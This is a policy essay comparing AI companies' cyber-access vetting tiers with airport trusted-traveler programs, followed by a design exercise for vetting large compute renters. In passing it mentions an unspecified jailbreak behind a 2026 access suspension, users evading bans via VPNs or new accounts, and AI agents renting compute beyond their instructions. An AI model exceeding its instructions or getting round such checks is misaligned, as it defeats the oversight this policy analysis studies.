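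According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual who wants Defense Access shows an ID, describes their security work and accepts the program's terms. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access needs much more evidence, including proof of the organization's security program and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team must also provide professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report, and the organization must attest that it has certain security controls, including background checks. Anthropic and the U.S. government together review applications for Specialized Access.

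Neither company lets individuals apply for the higher tiers. At OpenAI, a person's access also depends on which account they are using. A user with Blue approval can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, in a workspace that OpenAI has approved for Red, but gets the standard refusals on a personal account.

This could mean that the companies consider person-level vetting too weak for their most dangerous capabilities. Organizations are also easier to deal with, since they can control their employees' devices and have more to lose from a lawsuit. But the difference between a person and an organization can be partly a matter of paperwork. A security firm applying for Red Team Access can cite a recent credit in its own name for finding a vulnerability listed in the public CVE catalogue. A lone expert couldn't apply, but they might qualify after registering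 a company and meeting the security requirements.

### What the companies still watch

Even after approval, OpenAI's safeguards can block or slow a member's request, or send it to a different model. Members may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell their access or pass it on to customers.

Anthropic keeps the data of everyone in its program to help detect misuse, unless their organization has an exemption. Its staff can review requests that automated systems flag. The program leaves the safeguards for biology unchanged, so a security researcher with Red Team Access still can't get extra help with dangerous biological research.

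The monitoring matters because a stated purpose is easy to fake. Testing a company's server with its consent can involve the same requests as breaking into it, and the model usually has no way to confirm that consent. With monitoring, AI companies can at least notice if someone who applied to analyze malware is attacking hospitals instead.

Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that regulators and AI companies would struggle to separate risky cybersecurity work from routine work, and that broad KYC duties could drive innovators out of the field. It favors first raising penalties, funding enforcement and improving ordinary security practices. The objection is fairly strong against a mandate covering everyone who does security work, but weaker against these two programs, because they are voluntary and ordinary users can already review code and fix known flaws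 without joining.

### Refusals and corrections

OpenAI won't manually override a verification result or explain the details of a decision, so a developer it refuses may never learn why. Some applicants get another attempt. Applicants who fail verification keep the access they already had, as refused PreCheck applicants do.

In one forum post, *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer reported submitting an ID and a selfie, being told that verification had succeeded, and then finding the status "Identity rejected" with no option to retry. In another thread, *Organization could not be verified*, a user wrote that OpenAI had reset a failed check, and that inviting a second account to the organization and verifying that one had worked. These complaints are unconfirmed, and people who pass rarely post about it. But if the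 second user is right, the result depended partly on who got a reply from staff, and a refusal was easy to get around.

OpenAI has admitted to a technical problem in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual members of Daybreak Blue and told them to apply again, without promising to restore their access. It didn't say how many people this affected. The members had done nothing wrong but had to prove their eligibility again, much like a traveler who has to clear up a record that belongs to someone else.

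Anthropic's process is somewhat more open. Someone who runs out of attempts at the ID check can ask staff to review it, and customers can appeal account bans. Applicants to the cyber program can reapply after seven days with better evidence. Anthropic may still narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. That wording is close to TSA's and CBP's.

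### Persona and the storage of IDs

Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to check identities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona collects and holds the IDs and selfies, while Anthropic sets the rules for using and deleting them. Anthropic can view the records, for instance when it reviews an appeal, but doesn't store the images itself. It says it won't train models on them.

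TechRadar reported that some users still worried about other uses of their data, and they have some grounds for this. Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who people are, but its contract also lets Persona use it to improve its fraud prevention. That purpose is fairly ordinary for an identity company, but it differs from confirming one customer's identity. Anthropic also refers to retention limits without telling customers how long they are.

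OpenAI's customers have raised similar complaints. In the forum thread *Organization Verification Policy*, a participant objected that the identity vendor didn't disclose in its developer documentation how long it kept data or which other databases it consulted.

### Customers with Russian passports

Neither company offers its services everywhere, and a passport can show where a customer comes from. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль* ("Neural network introduces passport control") that hundreds of Russians lost access to Anthropic's Claude in the spring of 2026. More complaints followed in October, from Russians and from customers in China. Some paying subscribers lost their accounts immediately after submitting a Russian passport.

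Claude isn't officially available in Russia, so many users there hide their location with a VPN and pay through intermediaries. Yuri Brisov, a lawyer, told Kommersant that he thinks Anthropic is cracking down on such arrangements worldwide and isn't targeting Russians in particular. That would explain many of the bans, but not those of Russians who live in countries where Claude is available and say their appeals failed, which UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* reported. Other users passed the identity check with Russian driver's licenses, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't reject all Russian documents. Anthropic hasn't publicly explained the individual cases.

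The bans may not keep out determined users. The founder of a Russian company told Kommersant that one of his employees had lost access, registered a new account and kept working.

### The June 2026 order on foreign nationals

On June 12, 2026, the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Mythos 5, its most powerful model, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for general use. The restriction lasted 18 days. A U.S. official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

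The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It probably had little choice, because it had checked the identity of only some customers, and those checks often wouldn't have shown whether a customer was a foreigner. Anthropic accepts driver's licenses, and a U.S. driver's license doesn't prove citizenship. PreCheck, by contrast, requires proof of citizenship or immigration status from every applicant.

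In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. It argued that the technique exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, though it had a commercial interest in saying so. Its complaint about the missing reason is harder to dismiss, and resembles those of people who lose Global Entry without an explanation.

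According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government let more than 100 U.S. companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June. The government withdrew its export controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the models no longer needed a license even for "deemed" exports, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreigner already in the country.

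The supercomputing centres bar citizens of a few countries, whereas the June order barred all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, regardless of their conduct. A company that had already recorded its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans, so such orders give AI companies a reason to collect far more identity data than they do now.

### How these systems compare with PreCheck

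| | PreCheck | Supercomputing centres | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | TSA | The centre and the project's PI | The company, with the U.S. government involved in Anthropic's top tier |
| What they check | Criminal, immigration and terrorism records | Project membership, citizenship, sanctions and restricted-party lists | IDs, business records, evidence of security work |
| Does approval carry over? | Yes, to PreCheck lanes at different airports | No, each centre runs its own accounts | Not to other AI companies |
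| Is use watched afterwards? | Screening on every trip, plus recurrent vetting | The centre can review use | Automated safeguards, some data retention and human review |

OpenAI and Anthropic don't list a criminal-records search among their requirements for individuals. For the higher tiers, Anthropic relies on employers' background checks and looks for signs of professional standing. A certification or a credited discovery is more relevant to cybersecurity than a decades-old robbery conviction, but it is better evidence of skill than of good intentions, and an attacker may also be skilled. Researchers with a public reputation do, however, risk damaging it if they misuse their access.

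Approval doesn't carry over between companies, which is inconvenient. Someone with Daybreak Blue who wants Defense Access has to show Anthropic an ID and explain their work again. Even within Anthropic, approval for one organization's account doesn't extend to another, though an approved organization can link its accounts at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But separate decisions limit the damage from mistakes, because someone OpenAI wrongly refuses can still apply to Anthropic.

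Both cyber programs control what a model will help with, but don't give anyone chips to run their own software. The companies can watch for misuse because every request goes to a model they control, while a cloud provider that rents out chips usually promises not to inspect the customer's code or data. The provider could ask applicants the same questions about purpose, but it would have much less information to check the answers against.

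## How a program for individual compute users could work, and where it would break

This section is a design exercise that adapts each part of PreCheck and Global Entry to one person who wants a lot of compute, to find where it fails. Nobody has proposed this program, and the applicant numbers, error rates and allowances are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. The running example is a solo developer who wants 33 H100 chips for three months, enough for a training run of 10^23 FLOP.

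### The trigger for vetting

Suppose the program covers anyone who rents at least 6,900 GPU-hours in a year, roughly enough for a run of 10^22 FLOP. Under a voluntary program, customers above that threshold who hadn't joined could still rent through a slower process, equivalent to the standard airport lane, in which the provider's staff would review the order by hand, ask for documents and raise the limit in stages. Under a mandatory program, they couldn't rent at all. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a mandatory program for frontier-scale compute, with providers denying it to anyone the scheme hasn't verified and approved. PreCheck's mistakes are tolerable because a wrongly refused traveler can still use the standard lane. A mandatory program for individual compute users would leave a wrongly refused person with no such alternative, so the design below is voluntary.

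The trigger will catch some harmless customers, such as an animator rendering a film, and miss some dangerous ones. For example, someone could run a downloaded model on eight chips for 30 days, which could produce a million personal messages, and use only 5,760 GPU-hours. If the government lowered the trigger to 5,000 GPU-hours, they could rent six chips instead and stay under it.

A provider might instead look for unusual patterns of use. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) finds it uncertain whether computation-heavy tasks that are open to misuse, such as searching code for vulnerabilities, would stand out to a provider. It is better to acknowledge that the program covers only people with training-sized projects and leave small-scale misuse to other safeguards, as Egan and Heim do with less advanced models.

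### Enrollment by a private vendor

PreCheck's enrollment step seems easy to copy. A developer would take a passport to an enrollment vendor, whose employee would compare the photo with the developer's face, take fingerprints and send the file to the government. The vendor would not decide who is approved, and it should have no stake in any company that rents out chips.

The appointment also needs a way to link later logins to the vetted person, because a cloud customer logs in remotely, while a traveler can be recognized by face at the checkpoint. The vendor could register a physical security key at the counter and give it to the customer, so that logging in requires it.

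People will probably try harder to fool this counter than PreCheck's, because chips are worth more than a shorter airport line. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors say the men put serial-number stickers on dummy servers to deceive inspectors, and that one of them posed as an assistant from the local law firm. The case doesn't involve cloud accounts, but it shows that inspectors can't rely on labels or on what people say about who they are.

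The agency running the program could compare each applicant's photo with the one the passport office holds, which would catch a doctored document but not a passport obtained by fraud. It could also send testers with false papers to the vendors' counters.

Foreign developers are harder to enroll. Copying PreCheck's citizenship and residency rule would exclude many people who rent compute from American cloud providers. Vendors abroad could take fingerprints, but U.S. databases would hold little to compare them with. The program would need agreements with other governments, as Global Entry has. Developers from countries without an agreement would have to use the slower process, which would be unfair to most of them.

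### The government check

The equivalent of TSA's security threat assessment would be a search of sanctions lists, restricted-party lists, open warrants and criminal records. TSA's list of disqualifying offenses omits computer intrusion, so it would need rewriting. A better list might add that offense and cover export violations, identity fraud and weapons offenses, with time limits that applicants can read before paying.

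Some of these records are directly relevant to the decision. If the law forbids a provider from dealing with someone, the check should find that person's name. The case for using these records is much weaker for everyone else, because there's no good evidence that a criminal record predicts misuse of AI.

Professional evidence, such as published research, would help a little. OpenAI and Anthropic already consider this kind of evidence for cybersecurity work. Such evidence mostly shows that the applicant has a plausible reason to want compute, and relying on it penalizes newcomers.

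### How many people the check would wrongly flag

Suppose 100,000 people apply and ten of them intend serious harm. A check that flags half of those ten and 1% of everyone else would correctly flag five people and wrongly flag about 1,000.

The share of flagged applicants who intend harm is

*hs* / [*hs* + (*N* − *h*)*f*]

where *N* is the number of applicants, *h* the number with harmful intent, *s* the share of those whom the check flags, and *f* the share of other applicants it flags. In this example the answer is about 0.5%, so a reviewer who picked a flagged file at random would have about a 1 in 200 chance of picking a dangerous applicant.

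Each row below changes the starting assumptions in one respect.

| Assumption | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Wrong flags per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 1,000 | 5 | 200 |
| Check flags 90% of harmful applicants | 9 | 1,000 | 1 | 111 |
| Check flags 10% of harmful applicants | 1 | 1,000 | 9 | 1,000 |
| Check flags 0.1% of other applicants | 5 | 100 | 5 | 20 |
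| Check flags 2.4% of other applicants | 5 | 2,400 | 5 | 480 |
| 100 harmful applicants instead of 10 | 50 | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Half of each group is foreign, and the check flags only 10% of harmful foreigners | 3 | 1,000 | 7 | 333 |

The 2.4% is CBP's refusal rate across its trusted traveler programs, which gives some idea of how often a strict agency turns applicants down. The other rates are not based on any comparable figure.

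The third row may be the most realistic if attackers adapt. A group that knows the agency searches criminal records can choose an applicant who has none. In the worst case, the records are unrelated to misuse, and the check flags harmful people at the same 1% rate as everyone else. It would have about a 10% chance of catching any of the ten harmful applicants, and it would flag 1,000 innocent ones.

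Whether 1,000 wrong flags are too many depends on what happens after a flag. If each one leads to a refusal that costs the applicant $5,000 in delay and lost work, the total is $5 million, so the five correct refusals have to prevent at least $1 million of harm each, on average. If four of the five refused attackers find compute elsewhere, the remaining refusal has to prevent $5 million of harm. A major cyberattack could easily do more harm than that, but an ordinary scam would not.

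Human review would prevent most wrongful refusals, if it works. Suppose reviewers spend four hours on each of the 1,005 flagged files, which is about a year's work for two people, and that they clear 95% of the innocent applicants and one of the five harmful ones. That leaves 50 wrongful refusals and four correct ones, and the harm each correct refusal has to prevent falls to about $62,500, before counting attackers who go elsewhere. But the audit of Global Entry found that reviewers can also clear the wrong people, and reviewers of compute applications would have less experience than Global Entry's and a vaguer idea of what to look for.

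In the starting case, vetting would also miss five people who intend harm, and they would get trusted status and easier access to chips. The program can improve security only if providers keep some scrutiny of members and use the effort they save to scrutinize other customers. The same condition applies to PreCheck.

### A credential that several providers accept

PreCheck members use the same Known Traveler Number with every participating airline. A compute credential could work in much the same way:

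1. After approving the developer, the program issues a digital credential that works only with the registered security key.
2. The developer presents it when ordering chips.
3. The provider's system asks the program whether the credential is still valid and how much compute it covers.
4. The program answers without sending fingerprints, court records or the reasons for its decision.

The provider should make this query every time. DHS OIG found that some CBP officers let Global Entry members leave the arrivals area without verifying the receipts printed by the old kiosks, so someone could have used a forged receipt to get through. Software that does not start an order without a valid response avoids that particular weakness.

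Portability also spreads mistakes. An attacker who passes once gets easier access everywhere if every provider has to accept the credential, and if every provider also learns about refusals, they may all become suspicious of an innocent person who fails once.

The program could avoid the second problem by confirming approvals and never sharing refusals. A provider then couldn't tell a refused developer from one who had never applied. This works well while membership is rare, but if nearly all large customers joined, the lack of a credential would itself look bad. The secrecy also means a provider gets no warning about someone the government thinks is dangerous, though sanctions lists would still cover the clearest cases.

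Approving a person doesn't settle what that person may do at work. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined programs that give academics access to frontier AI and compared ten in detail. In eight or nine of the ten, the public terms didn't establish a clear way for researchers who won access to use it as intended without their institution's involvement. Lavinda calls this gap between winning access and using it the authorization gap. The count comes from model-assisted coding of published terms and includes unclear cases, so it doesn't show how many researchers were unable to use their access.

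The gap would be at least as wide for a company. A vetted engineer might want to train a model on customer data that their employer doesn't allow on rented machines. A company account should therefore need both the engineer's credential and the company's approval of the project. Requiring both would make the credential less convenient, and the provider would still have to verify that the company exists and find out who owns it.

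It may be better to make the identity check portable and let each provider decide whether to accept an order. That would save the developer most of the repeated paperwork without forcing providers to trust one another's judgment. It would also make the credential less valuable, since a provider could still refuse its holder.

### Tying the credential to use

The credential has no equivalent of the airport X-ray machine, since a provider usually can't read a customer's code or data.

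The person at the keyboard may not be the member. A security key makes it harder to steal an account, but members can lend their keys or place orders for friends. The provider could ask for a fresh live photo before any large order, which would stop casual lending but not a member who wants to help someone else. The program can only hold members responsible for whatever runs on their credentials. That will deter people with careers to protect more than people who were recruited for their clean records.

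Software agents complicate this further. A developer might let an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions) rent chips, start jobs and shut them down. If each rental required a live photo, the agent couldn't rent chips on its own. The member could instead issue the agent its own key, with an expiry date and a cap of, say, 500 GPU-hours (about $1,500 at $3 an hour) that it could exceed only with the member's confirmation. Having a member's name on the account wouldn't be enough to stop the rogue AI customers that Egan and Heim worry about, because orders from an agent that has exceeded its instructions look the same as orders from one that is following them. The cap would at least limit how much the agent could rent before a person noticed.

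Other people may also get the compute indirectly, through a member. The November 2026 export rule already raises this problem for data centers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), suppliers and operators may need to know about their customers' customers, and existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer who trains a model for a company from a restricted country. A freelance developer could do that without knowing who the ultimate client was. The program could ban members from reselling chip time and require them to name clients on large projects, but the provider would mostly have to trust them to comply.

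A customer can also split a project among several providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that each provider's records cover only its own service and leave out computers that people own. A credential has an advantage over separate checks here because it can carry a single allowance across providers.

Suppose the program approves our developer for 69,000 GPU-hours and issues ten electronic vouchers worth 6,900 each. A provider has to redeem a voucher before starting each 6,900 GPU-hours of work, and the program then marks it as spent. The developer can use three providers but can't spend the same voucher twice. The providers never exchange customer lists, which should reduce the antitrust problem of competitors sharing information. The program would learn where each member rents compute, unless its designers used cryptography to hide this.

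The vouchers don't stop several approved people from pooling their allowances. Worse, someone who never joins could rent just under the trigger at each of many companies, and nobody would add up the total. To close that gap, every provider would have to identify even its small customers and report their use to a common system. A voluntary program for a minority would then become mandatory identification for everyone who rents compute.

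A user's purpose is the hardest thing to check. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers to declare what they are running, compare the declaration with an automated classification of the workload, and follow up when the two don't match. If a customer claimed to be rendering a film but the workload looked like model training, the provider could ask for an explanation, as a bank does about a suspicious payment, and slow the job down in the meantime.

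This catches lies about the type of work but not about its purpose. Avellar and Grunewald give a low effectiveness rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, even for companies with public records. A developer working alone may have no line of business to use in the comparison.

Providers could go further and scan some customers' content automatically. But *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* questions whether monitoring on the required scale would be legally and commercially viable, even with methods that protect privacy, so I wouldn't design a program that depends on it. Baseline screening for compute would therefore have to be rougher checks on quantity, timing and declared type of work, which are much weaker than an airport X-ray.

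### Renewal and re-checks

Global Entry checks members daily and, according to DHS OIG, vets them again whenever they use it on arrival. A compute program would vet users again through the query at each large order, and it could repeat its search of sanctions lists every day.

The traveler programs' five-year term seems too long for an approved compute allowance, since a developer's work can change a lot in that time. At an annual renewal, users could describe their current projects and retake the live photo, while their fingerprints stay valid for five years. Egan and Heim would also have providers review customers again when they buy more compute than the stated project should need, or when their usage no longer fits its stated purpose. These signs are probably more useful than an arrest record, because they show how the customer is buying and using compute.

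But a re-check can interrupt work in progress. If the program suspends our developer on day 60 of 90, the 33 chips will already have run for 47,520 GPU-hours, worth about $143,000. A saved copy of the partly trained model would preserve most of that work, though the developer might lose the reserved chips and miss a deadline.

An ordinary doubt about a user should therefore block new orders but let the current job finish. The provider could still stop a job at once if someone identified a specific and urgent danger. Officials might start labeling ordinary doubts urgent, so the program should require a written reason for each immediate stop and a second official's review within a day or two. It should also bar suspensions based on records of lawful protest, given the disputes over Global Entry.

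### Refusal, removal and appeal

A compute program's refusal letters should be at least as specific as TSA's. Each would identify the record, the agency that holds it and the rule it triggers. A reviewer not involved in the refusal would have 30 days to answer an appeal.

The live query solves part of the redress problem. Providers wouldn't keep their own copies of the decision, so a correction would take effect at every provider from the developer's next order. Correcting the decision wouldn't correct the underlying record, which might still cause problems for the developer in some other check.

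The program should also guarantee removed members time to download their files, perhaps 30 days. Unlike a traveler whom TSA drops from PreCheck, a cloud customer may have months of data and a half-trained model on the provider's machines. In the rare case where the model itself is the danger, the provider could hold the files while the customer appeals.

There is no good way to handle an appeal when an intelligence agency objects to an applicant and won't reveal why. A reviewer with security clearance could read the file and question the agency, and the applicant could get a short summary. This is better than no review, but the reviewer might never think of the innocent explanation that the applicant would have offered. The applicant's main protection is that they can still use the slower process.

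Reports from providers raise a separate legal problem. *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), argued that the 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers would make providers disclose information protected by the Stored Communications Act without a subpoena or other legal process. A program that had providers report suspicious members to the government could face the same objection. Members might consent to such reports when they enroll, though consent means less if large orders are impractical without it.

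### What the program would cost

Enrolling 100,000 compute users would cost $7.7 million at IDEMIA's PreCheck price of $76.75 each, or $12 million at Global Entry's $120. The true cost would almost certainly be higher, because those programs spread the cost of their computer systems over millions of members.

In PreCheck, each first application costs $38 to $46 for the vendor's share, the FBI's fingerprint check and TSA's vetting staff. If the program also spends a fixed amount *F* on systems, security and management over five years, and *N* people apply, the fee has to be about $40 + *F*/*N*.

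| Fixed cost over five years | 100,000 applicants | 10,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $140 | $1,040 |
| $50 million | $540 | $5,040 |

The fixed costs are guesses. The table leaves out the review of flagged files, which would add only about $4 per applicant if each flagged file took four hours at $100 an hour. It also leaves out annual renewals, appeals and what providers spend on monitoring how members use chips.

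That last item could be the largest. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that U.S. financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. This is roughly $157 per American adult, more than Global Entry charges for five years of membership. Banks monitor huge numbers of transactions and many corporate customers, so the figure doesn't carry over directly. The division of costs between government and industry is more informative. FinCEN, the Treasury office that enforces the rules, got $229 million in the 2024 federal budget, less than 1% of what the institutions spent in 2022. A compute program could also cost the government little and providers a lot, and providers would presumably pass the cost on to customers.

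A fee of $540 is small next to our developer's bill of about $208,000, but it is a bigger obstacle for a student who wants the option of running a large project and may never run one. If such people stay away, *N* falls and the fee rises for everyone who remains. Providers could prevent this by splitting the fixed costs in proportion to the large orders they sell, leaving applicants to pay only the $40. They would have a reason to agree if the credential replaced enough of their own paperwork.

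### Gains for honest users and investigators

Most members would never misuse compute, so their convenience is a large part of the case for the program. A developer who wants chips from three providers may currently have to explain the same project and send the same documents three times. With a credential, the developer would go through the identity check once and could get a large order approved the same day.

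Suppose membership takes one hour to obtain and saves each approved developer three hours of forms and correspondence over its term. The 99,000 or so honest applicants who pass would save a net total of about 198,000 hours. If the 1,000 wrongly flagged applicants each lost 20 hours, their losses would total 20,000 hours. The program could easily save time overall even if it caught nobody, although the wrongly flagged applicants would be worse off.

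Developers would also leave fewer copies of their passports with cloud companies if the program barred providers from collecting the documents again. But the vendor or the agency would then hold many identity records in one place, making it a target for thieves. Keeping only the fingerprints and a note that the documents were valid would reduce the damage from a breach.

The program would help investigators identify suspects after a crime. Heim and colleagues list attribution and forensics among the uses of providers' records, and think that detailed records could stay confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings required them. If police traced an attack to rented chips today, the trail might end with a false name and a stolen card. Under the program, it would lead to someone who had shown a passport in person. That person might be a victim of account theft, but would still be a much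 better lead. The records would help only if the attacker used a member's account, and the most careful attackers would rent below the trigger.

### Government, provider or independent body

The government has an advantage as the decision-maker because it holds the criminal and immigration records and can't lawfully hand all of them to a cloud company. Courts can also make it explain its decisions, at least in some cases. But BIS, the export-control office and the agency that knows the most about chips, may lack the capacity. Avellar and Grunewald say it has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 wouldn't fully close the gap. They focus on methods private companies can carry out alongside BIS.

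Political control is a further concern. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary on the June 2026 order against Anthropic from the British defense and security think tank RUSI, describes decisions about access to frontier models as moving quietly out of open politics. It notes that another order that month provided for an early government preview of certain models, using a classified threshold. If a compute program also used a classified standard, applicants couldn't prepare for it. Different parts of the government may also disagree about the standard. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed its November rule, and WilmerHale takes that announcement as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule.

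Providers know what their customers order and can stop a job within minutes. Airlines play a similar role when they verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, though TSA decides who gets PreCheck. If providers also decided who could join the program, their interest in sales would push them to approve big customers and could push them to refuse small ones. A $21,000 order with a 5% profit margin earns the provider about $1,000, so a $500 review would take about half of that profit, and any threat of a fine would make refusal even more attractive.

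Compliance would depend heavily on enforcement, as it did in banking. According to Egan and Heim, U.S. regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also became more evasive. Cloud companies would probably react the same way, making little effort to vet users until the first large fine and refusing too many of them afterward.

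An independent body could be less exposed to both kinds of pressure. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors accredited by BIS could check whether chip exporters had investigated their customers properly. No such accreditation system exists yet, and the auditors would mainly review companies' procedures. A body that admitted individuals would need more authority than these auditors, as well as access to government records or at least the government's answers to specific questions about an applicant.

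The vetting body's independence would depend on who paid it. If several bodies competed and applicants could choose among them, the most lenient would attract the most business. If providers chose, they would prefer the one that approved the most customers. To avoid this, the program could assign applicants at random and pay the bodies from a common fund. It could also use a single body, which would remove the competition but leave applicants with no alternative if that body was slow or unreasonable.

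Dividing the work among the government, an independent body and compute providers seems better than giving all of it to one of them. The government would search its records and report only matches to the published list. Secret evidence would go through a separate procedure. The independent body would decide on membership, and a different panel within it would hear appeals. Providers would control their own machines and could pause a suspicious job, but couldn't cancel a membership.

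Under this arrangement, when something goes wrong, the provider can blame the membership body, which can blame the agency that supplied the record. Anyone who has dealt with DHS TRIP might recognize this problem. The program would need one office that takes the developer's complaint and stays responsible for it until somebody fixes the error.
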